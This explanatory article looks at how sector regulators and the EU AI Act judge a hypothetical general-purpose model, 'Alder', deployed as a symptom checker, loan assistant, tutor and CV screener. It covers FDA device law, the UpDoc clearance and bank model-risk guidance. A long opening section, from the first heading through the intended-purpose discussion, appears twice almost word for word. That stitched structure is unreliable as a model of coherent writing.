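# When health, finance, education and employment regulators judge the same AI model differently, and how developers respond

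## What does a regulator judge when it judges an AI model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on a very large body of data that can do many unrelated tasks, such as answering medical questions, drafting a loan memo, explaining fractions or comparing job applications. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company that trains the model (the developer) usually sells access to it, and hospitals, banks, schools, employers and software firms (the deployers) put it to use. Health, finance, education and employment each have their own regulators, who rule on uses of a model and seldom on a model by name. A regulator may allow a use, allow it on conditions, ban it, or find that it lies outside the rules.

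Suppose a developer trains a model called Alder, and four organisations deploy it. A health company builds a symptom checker on it, a bank builds a loan assistant that recommends whom to lend to, a school gives its pupils an Alder tutor, and an employer buys an Alder-based CV screener that ranks applicants. The medical regulator clears the symptom checker on conditions, while the employment regulator orders the employer to switch the CV screener off. Whether these decisions show that the regulators disagree about Alder depends on what each of them examined.

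### From trained weights to finished product

Every deployment is built on weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Different people control different parts of what is built on top of them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found no consistent line between a "model" and a "system". It proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that the system is the model plus an interface, its configuration and any other parts. The last column below applies this test to the CV screener.

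| Layer | In the CV screener | Who usually controls it | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Alder itself | Developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Extra parameters trained on past job adverts | Developer or software firm | Yes |
| Standing instructions (the "system prompt") | An order to rank applicants against the job description | Software firm | No |
| Connected data | The employer's applicant files | Employer | No |
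| Filters | A program that removes names and ages | Developer, software firm or both | Only if it has trained parameters |
| Tools | Permission to send rejection emails | Software firm and employer | No |
| Users and oversight | A recruiter who reads the top ten CVs | Employer | No |

In practice, developers don't clearly separate models from systems, because they sell the weights together with filters and instructions and call the whole bundle a model. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filters.

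A court can decide a case on the upper layers. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The defendants argued that the capacity to write sexual text came with the model. The court took their changes to the system prompt, their configuration of the safety limits and their design of the conversations as evidence that they had meant to elicit such text. This was a criminal ruling about a product, and no sector regulator took part, but the same reasoning applies to the CV screener. If it marks down older applicants, the cause may lie in Alder's weights, in the instruction to prefer "recent graduates", or in a recruiter who never reads past the tenth name. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues more generally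 that unfair outcomes emerge from interactions among models, data, institutional processes and human oversight.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that regulators assess and approve each deployment as a whole, under the law of a given place. It describes a deployment as six items: the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. Under this approach, nobody could answer the question "is Alder permitted?", because it covers only the model and leaves out the other five items.

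### Model, product, decision or firm

Regulators rarely had to ask what they were judging with older AI. A bank would train a model specifically for credit scoring, so the model and the product were nearly the same, and regulators could test it against known outcomes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces many current rules to that period and argues that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. With Alder, a regulator could judge at least four things.

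A regulator could judge the model itself. One chapter of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, takes this approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists duties that would require Alder's developer to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise the model's training data. The developer would also have to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents if the model counted as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These duties would be the same whether or not anyone used Alder to screen CVs.

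A regulator could judge the product, meaning the symptom checker as patients use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, not models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA limited its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI to the final user-facing device.

A regulator could judge a decision made using the model. A rejected applicant's discrimination complaint starts from the rejection, and the software matters only as part of the explanation. EU data protection law has a separate article on automated decisions. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to a recruitment tool.

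A regulator could instead judge the firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviews regulated firms' risk assessment processes and controls, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), so such a supervisor would ask how the bank checks its loan assistant and who can stop it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that American law often regulates firms themselves in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They want the same approach for the largest AI developers.

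Most sector regulators judge the product, the decision or the firm, because their statutes give them power over devices, lenders, schools and employers. The developer of the underlying model is often not involved. General AI laws are the main exception, but many of them are unclear about what they regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 52 legal and policy definitions of general-purpose AI and found that half describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU sense. The wording matters because a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can reach the hospital or bank that uses it.

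A verdict on one of these objects does not carry over to another, and a remedy for one may not fix a problem in another. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, in part because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The restriction applied to the product, but the problem lay partly in the model's weights. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures and user-rights tools. Sun and colleagues observe that it never said publicly whether it had removed the disputed data from the model or isolated it.

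### Intended purpose

Regulators that judge products first need to know what the product is for. The EU AI Act calls this the "intended purpose" and defines it in Article 3(12) as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. In EU law, a "provider" is whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, so a software firm that sells a CV screener built on Alder is a provider, and the employer who uses it is a deployer. US medical device law has a similar concept, "intended use".

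So the definition starts from what the provider has written and said. Alder can rank CVs, but that ability alone does not make the school's tutor a hiring tool.

The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. One example is a pupil asking the tutor about chest pain, which is predictable even though the tutor wasn't built for it. Intended purpose largely decides whether a system counts as high-risk, the Act's category for listed sensitive uses and regulated products. Foreseeable misuse matters mostly afterwards, when the provider of a high-risk system must include it in the risk assessment.

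A tool's classification makes a large difference to its duties. Nannini and colleagues compare two tools with the same architecture. One screens CVs and must meet all the high-risk duties, while the other summarises meeting notes and only has to meet transparency rules. Of the four Alder products, the CV screener would be high-risk, and so would the loan assistant if it assesses creditworthiness. The symptom checker would be high-risk if its purpose makes it a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Whether the tutor is high-risk depends on what the school has it do.

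The distinction between intended purpose and misuse is less clear for general-purpose systems than the definitions suggest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. This reading seems right to me, because the definition counts sales material as evidence alongside the contract.

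## What does a regulator judge when it judges an AI model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on a very large body of data that can do many unrelated tasks, such as answering medical questions, drafting a loan memo, explaining fractions or comparing job applications. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company that trains the model (the developer) usually sells access to it, and hospitals, banks, schools, employers and software firms (the deployers) use it. Health, finance, education and employment each have their own regulators, who rule on uses of a model and seldom on a model by name. A regulator may allow a use, allow it on conditions, ban it, or find that the rules don't cover it.

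Suppose a developer trains a model called Alder, and it is deployed in four ways. A health company builds a symptom checker on it, a bank builds a loan assistant that recommends whom to lend to, a school gives its pupils an Alder tutor, and an employer buys an Alder-based CV screener that ranks applicants. The medical regulator clears the symptom checker with conditions, while the employment regulator orders the employer to switch off the CV screener. Whether the two regulators disagree about Alder depends on what each of them examined.

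### From trained weights to finished product

Every deployment is built on weights, the numbers that training sets and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Different people control different parts of what is built on top of them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found no consistent distinction between a "model" and a "system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system is the model plus an interface, its configuration and any other parts. The last column below applies their definitions to the CV screener.

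| Layer | In the CV screener | Who usually controls it | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Alder itself | Developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Extra parameters trained on past job adverts | Developer or software firm | Yes |
| Standing instructions (the "system prompt") | An order to rank applicants against the job description | Software firm | No |
| Connected data | The employer's applicant files | Employer | No |
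| Filters | A program that removes names and ages | Developer, software firm or both | Only if it has trained parameters |
| Tools | Permission to send rejection emails | Software firm and employer | No |
| Users and oversight | A recruiter who reads the top ten CVs | Employer | No |

Developers don't consistently separate the model from the system around it. They often sell the weights with filters and instructions attached and call the whole bundle a model. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filters.

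The upper layers can decide a case. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The defendants argued that the model could already write sexual text. The court looked at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the conversations, and took this as evidence that they had shaped the chatbot to produce such text. This was a criminal ruling about a product and involved no sector regulator, but a regulator could reason the same way. If the CV screener disadvantages older applicants, the cause may lie in Alder's weights, in an instruction to prefer "recent graduates", or in a recruiter who reads only the first ten names. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues more generally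 that unfair outcomes emerge from interactions among models, data, institutional processes and human oversight.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that regulators approve deployments. It describes a deployment as a list of six items: the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. Regulators would assess the whole list under the law of a given place. Nobody could then answer the question "is Alder permitted?", because it specifies only the model.

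### Model, product, decision or firm

With older AI, the model and the product were nearly the same thing. A bank that wanted a credit-scoring model trained one for credit scoring, and evaluators could test it against known outcomes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces many current regulatory tools to that period and argues that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets. With Alder, a regulator could judge at least four things.

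A regulator could judge the model itself, as under one chapter of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), Alder's developer would have to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise the model's training data. If the model fell into the Act's "systemic risk" class, which starts at 10^25 computing operations in training, the developer would also have to run adversarial tests and report incidents. These duties are the same whether or not anyone uses Alder to screen CVs.

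A regulator could judge the product, meaning the symptom checker that patients use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, not models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI as covering only the final user-facing device.

A regulator could judge a decision made using the model. A rejected applicant's discrimination complaint starts from the rejection, and the software matters only in helping to explain it. EU data protection law has a separate article on automated decisions, which Nannini and colleagues list among the rules that apply to a recruitment tool.

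A regulator could instead judge the firm. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviews the risk assessment processes and controls of the firms it regulates. Such a regulator would want to know how a bank checks its loan assistant and who can stop it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that American regulators often take this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, and recommends it for the largest AI developers.

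Most sector regulators judge the product, the decision or the firm, because their powers cover devices, lenders, schools and employers. The developer of the underlying model is often not directly involved. General AI laws are the main exception, but many of them don't make clear what they regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 52 definitions and found that half describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU sense. This matters because a duty on a model falls on its developer, while a duty on a system can reach the hospital or bank that uses it.

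A regulator's judgment of one of these objects does not carry over to another, so a remedy applied to one can leave a problem in another unfixed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, in part because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The restriction applied to the product, but the problem lay partly in the weights. OpenAI got the service back by adding disclosures and user-rights tools, but Sun and colleagues observe that it did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the disputed data.

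### Intended purpose

A regulator of products first needs to know what the product is for. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act calls this the intended purpose and defines it as the use that the provider has in mind for the system, including where and under what conditions people should use it. A provider in EU law is whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name. A software firm that sells a CV screener built on Alder is a provider, and the employer who uses it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the text, also lists where to look for the purpose: the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. US device law uses a similar concept, "intended use".

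So the definition starts from what the provider has written and said. Alder can rank CVs, but that ability alone does not make the school's tutor a hiring tool.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may still result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a pupil might predictably ask the tutor about chest pain, even though it wasn't built for that. Intended purpose plays a large part in whether a system counts as high-risk, the Act's category for listed sensitive uses and regulated products. Foreseeable misuse matters mostly after that classification, when the provider of a high-risk system must include it in its risk assessment.

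The classification greatly affects which rules apply. Nannini and colleagues compare two tools with the same architecture. One screens CVs and must meet the full set of high-risk duties, while the other summarises meeting notes and must meet only transparency rules. Of the four Alder products, the CV screener would be high-risk, and so would the loan assistant if it assesses creditworthiness. The symptom checker would be high-risk if its purpose makes it a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The tutor's classification depends on what the school uses it for.

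For general-purpose systems, intended purpose and misuse are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

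A genuine exclusion, on the other hand, can move the duties to someone else. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. By changing the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer becomes its provider under the Act, with a provider's obligations. A lawyer interviewed there called this a potential "massive time bomb", since a company could become a provider without noticing.

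The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the guidelines are a draft and do not bind the courts. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### When two verdicts differ

Back to the newspaper report that regulators disagree about Alder. There are four quite different things that could lie behind it.

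- Different facts: the symptom checker has a filter that blocks dangerous advice, and the tutor has none.
- Different legal tests: Alder gives vaguer answers to people who write in imperfect English, and the medical regulator asks whether the advice is still safe, while the employment regulator asks whether some national groups get fewer interviews.
- Different tolerance for risk: two regulators both find that Alder states a falsehood in two answers out of a hundred, and only one of them accepts that rate.
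- A gap: device law covers the symptom checker, and no sector's rules cover a general chatbot that gives the same patient the same answer.

A contradiction, strictly, needs two regulators who look at the same facts, ask the same question and give opposite answers. Different facts fail that condition at once, even though the weights are identical. Different legal tests fail it too, because a tool can be safe and discriminatory at the same time. (Two tests can still collide in practice, if one regulator orders a bank to keep records that another orders it to delete. Then the bank has a real conflict on its hands, though it is one between duties and not between findings about Alder.)

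Different tests led to very different outcomes for the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints but did not restrict the matching algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the stored faceprints as biometric data under their privacy laws, and Clearview can no longer operate there. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law. The case covers one product across countries, so it doesn't show how often different tests lead to different outcomes between sectors.

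Of the four, only a difference in risk tolerance can amount to a contradiction, and only when the stakes are similar. A false statement about a drug dose can do more harm than one about the Tudors, so it makes sense to set a stricter limit for a clinic than for a classroom. If the likely harm is about the same and the limits still differ, at least one regulator has probably set the wrong limit.

In a gap, only one regulator has reached a verdict, so there is no contradiction. A gap may matter more to the public than the other three. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer generative AI tools were multiplying while no medical device on the market used the technology in a regulated way.

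Tests can establish whether Alder behaves differently in the clinic and the hiring office, but not which legal question a regulator should ask or how many errors a society should tolerate.

### What a developer can do about it

A developer that wants to keep selling to every sector can respond in three ways. Segmentation means giving each sector its own version, behaviour or terms on top of the same underlying model. Alder for banks might come with an audit log, and Alder for schools with an age filter. Applying the strictest rule everywhere means building all four products to the most demanding sector's rule, so that the tutor gets the testing that the symptom checker needs. Gaming means changing labels, disclaimers or legal form to escape a rule while the use stays the same. The health company might rename its symptom checker a "wellness companion", add a line saying that it gives no medical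 advice, and change nothing else.

The fourth response is to leave the sector. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar choice for companies that run general-purpose agent platforms and cannot predict what customers will do with them. Such a company can exclude uses in employment, credit or healthcare by contract and technical means, or it can design for the most demanding tier of regulation it can foresee.

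Exit and gaming may both begin with the same clause in a usage policy (the contract terms on what customers may do with the model), so the policy alone may not distinguish them. If Alder's developer forbids hiring uses and then blocks them, it has left the sector, but if it forbids them and still seeks recruiters as customers, it is gaming the rule.

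## What do health and financial regulators say about the same model?

Alder's developer needs to know what each regulator would ask of each product before it can sensibly choose among segmentation, following the strictest rule, gaming and exit. In 2026, US health and bank regulators both published documents that address generative AI, the class of models that produce new text, images or other content, which includes Alder. The bank regulators mainly set it aside. Neither group judged a named model in these documents. The health evidence covers a diabetes app that the FDA has cleared and a proposal for testing future devices, while the finance evidence covers rules for banks rather than products.

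### Intended use in US device law

The FDA has device powers only over medical devices. *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's guidance on low-risk health products, reproduces the statutory definition, which covers products meant to diagnose an illness or another condition, or to cure, ease, treat or prevent one.

The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines a product's intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Labels, advertising and statements can show that intent, and so can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA can even take into account that a company knows people use its product for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises it for. But an authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that health professionals use it in an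 unapproved way.

A "not for medical use" clause in Alder's terms would therefore be one piece of evidence among several. Studies have found general chatbots giving advice like that of a medical device, and a developer that knows about such use can't safely rely on the clause alone.

Intended use can also change along the supply chain. A seller that intends an article for uses other than those its supplier intended must label it for the new uses. The health company that turns Alder into a symptom checker is responsible for the symptom checker's intended use, regardless of what Alder's developer intended.

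### Software for doctors and software for patients

Congress has taken some software out of the device definition. One exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. In its guidance on the exclusion, the FDA (2026) lists four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
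- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An Alder tool that gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, with the guideline behind each one, might qualify, but it could have difficulty meeting the last condition. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used, and a company that rents Alder may not have that information.

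A small change in how a model is used can change how a regulator treats it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a doctor to consider. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure are more likely to accept an automated suggestion without checking it.

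This guidance covers patients in much less detail. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the device definition, and the FDA refers to older policies for how it treats such software. It promises to update those policies with more examples. One of them, which matters a great deal for symptom checkers, lists software functions for which the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. The list includes software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a professional, as well as questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Both entries describe rather fixed tools, and it is unclear whether an open conversation with Alder belongs on the same list.

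The wellness guidance offers another way to avoid device regulation, for low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. An Alder sleep coach could qualify, and could mention some chronic diseases if it kept to well-accepted claims, such as that good sleep habits may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The policy doesn't cover products that diagnose a disease or guide its treatment. A company can easily check for those functions in an app with fixed screens, but it can't read every answer from a generative model in advance, and a sleep coach built on one may start giving medical advice when a user mentions chest pain.

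### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions and a comment period that ended on 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes the paper as early consultation. The paper isn't draft guidance, doesn't set expectations for evidence, and doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. The tests below therefore show how the FDA is thinking, but companies don't have to pass them yet.

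The paper starts with a grid for sorting risks. One axis measures how independently a software function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out four positions on it:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
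- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can rank high too. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites examples from the discussion paper in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk.

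Several features could move a function up the grid. Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer, so the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk. It would also assess software over realistic conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, interprets the paper to mean that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't make directive advice any less directive, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm, says the FDA is still considering this. A company would be unwise to depend on the disclaimer under either reading.

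The grid ranks risks but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny it would apply to each region, or how the regions correspond to its existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The FDA also leaves open which generative functions are devices, so the uncertainty about symptom checkers remains.

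For devices that need review, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would expect a selection suited to the device:

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device escalates as symptoms develop; false reassurance and needless escalation both count as failures |
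| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift over a long conversation; refusing too much also fails |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
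| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity for people with different health literacy, empathy, coercive language, over-reliance by users |
| Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of information |
| Subgroup performance | Differences across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
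| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, and a human check before irreversible actions |

A health company couldn't pass these tests just by making Alder more cautious. A symptom checker that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly on the first element, and one that refused most questions would do badly on the second. The subgroup element overlaps with discrimination law, since it would detect worse advice for people who write in a dialect. But the FDA would ask whether the device is safe and effective for those people, not whether a lender or employer has treated them unlawfully.

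Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in actual care, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The lightest approach is to run the device on real inputs from past patients. In "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside live care, but its outputs don't affect treatment. Trained actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge how the device handles real cases. The most demanding approach is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, and the FDA doesn't expect every device to need one.

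For the many medical questions that have no single correct answer, testers need something else to compare the device with. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The median is probably the easier standard to meet, since half of all clinicians do no better.

### Testing the finished device

Under the proposal, the FDA would evaluate the device as patients or doctors use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on. This approach follows from device law, because the symptom checker has a medical intended use and Alder may have none. It also makes technical sense, because a medical benchmark score for Alder wouldn't cover the instructions, data and filters that the health company adds.

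However, the company responsible for the device doesn't control its most important component. If the developer updates Alder, the symptom checker may behave differently even though the health company has changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates and respond to them. It raises the possibility of using contracts, technical controls and voluntary master files, through which developers could give the FDA confidential information about their models. A manufacturer could also use a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make changes without a new submission if the FDA has approved them in advance.

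Because generative devices are hard to test fully before launch, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this change since 2024 and sells related services, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That argument is reasonable, but monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened in real use, possibly with a patient who acted on it. That risk seems tolerable for poison ivy but much less so for chest pain.

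### Has the FDA already cleared a language model?

UpDoc, a diabetes app, appears to contradict MedTech Dive's statement that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) is dated 23 December 2025.

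UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A health care provider enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text. According to Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model, only a "Conversation Service". The FDA cleared the app through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dosing product called d-Nav. The summary compares the insulins that each product supports but doesn't discuss the conversation as a difference. The entries for non-clinical performance and clinical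 studies are both "Not applicable", although UpDoc did submit software documentation and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

The summary also includes a change control plan. UpDoc may add Spanish or Mandarin, new insulin products and new ways of entering data, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The listed changes do not include replacing the language model.

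If UpDoc's maker has described its product correctly, a regulated device does use a language model, and MedTech Dive's statement is too broad. But UpDoc is not an example of the FDA clearing treatment decisions made by a language model, so a narrower version of the statement holds up. The public summary doesn't show whether reviewers examined the language model. They may have examined it in the confidential submission, but other companies can't learn from the summary what evidence would satisfy the FDA.

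### Model risk management in banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk management means guarding against harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. For a default model, bank staff would check whether the theory and data behind it make sense, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and keep monitoring it. They would also set out who is responsible for the model and how to check vendors' products.

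On 17 April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on the subject, most of which dated from 2011. They are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and place both outside the guidance. (Agentic AI can carry out tasks in several steps, often by using other software.)

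The loan assistant might have fallen outside the guidance even without that exclusion. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". If Alder writes a paragraph recommending that a loan be refused, that paragraph may not be a quantitative estimate. If Alder gives a 7% chance of default, it looks much more like a model under that definition, but the exclusion still applies.

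A bank could divide the work as UpDoc does, with Alder reading documents and talking to the applicant while a conventional statistical model estimates the risk. Like UpDoc's public summary, the guidance would cover only the conventional model and include no test for what the language model adds.

The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance without finding that it is safe for lending, and they plan to ask the public for information about how banks use it. The exclusion also has limited effect, because the guidance isn't enforceable on any bank. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank may well apply the same practices to Alder anyway, since it would lose money if the loan assistant made bad recommendations.

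### Reasons for refusing credit

The statutes that apply to lending remain in force even if the agencies withdraw their own guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify a consumer of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually considered.

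This duty makes no exception for generative AI, which creates a problem for a bank that relies on Alder. If a loan officer asks Alder why it recommended refusal, Alder will probably produce a clear, sensible answer, such as "high existing debt". But a language model's explanation of its output may not match what led to that output. The recommendation might have been different if the applicant had described the same job in other words. In that case, the bank's letter to the applicant would give the wrong reason for the refusal.

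A bank can reduce the problem by using a statistical model whose factors it can identify to make the decision, and using Alder only to draft the letter from those factors. It can also have a loan officer decide on the application's merits and record the reasons. That works only if the officer makes the decision, because an officer who approves every recommendation from Alder hasn't given the bank an independent reason for any of them.

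### The EU and the UK

Both Alder products can be high-risk under the EU AI Act, but for different reasons. The Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use only when it concerns individuals, so a loan assistant that assessed only companies would not be high-risk on that ground. Systems used to detect financial fraud are also exempt from that listing. The symptom checker would probably qualify through medical device law, because EU rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk rules start applying to credit in December 2027 and to medical devices in August 2028, so for eight months the loan assistant would face duties under the Act that the symptom checker did not.

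Once the rules apply, a bank will have to assess how its credit-scoring system affects fundamental rights before first using it. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a software firm that sells an Alder loan assistant, if its customers nearly always follow the assistant's recommendations.

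In the UK, Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority called in July 2026 for a review of whether general-purpose models themselves need regulation. Regulating the models would be a significant change from supervising firms, which affects Alder's developer mostly through its contract with the bank. The call may not lead to a rule, though, because the review might conclude that supervising firms is enough.

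### Two products, step by step

Under US law, whether the symptom checker is a medical device depends first on its intended use. The health company advertises it as a way for patients to find out what may be wrong with them, so it is intended for diagnosis and meets the device definition. The decision-support exclusion doesn't cover it because its users are patients, and it doesn't qualify as a wellness product because it suggests diagnoses.

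The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules if Alder only takes patients through a set list of symptoms and suggests when to see a doctor. If Alder advises a patient to change a drug dose or stay away from hospital, it goes well beyond the examples on the FDA's list, and the company should expect to need authorisation before selling it. Alder probably couldn't follow UpDoc's route, because UpDoc matched an earlier product with the same intended use and kept the language model away from dosing. The company would still have to deal with updates to Alder after authorisation.

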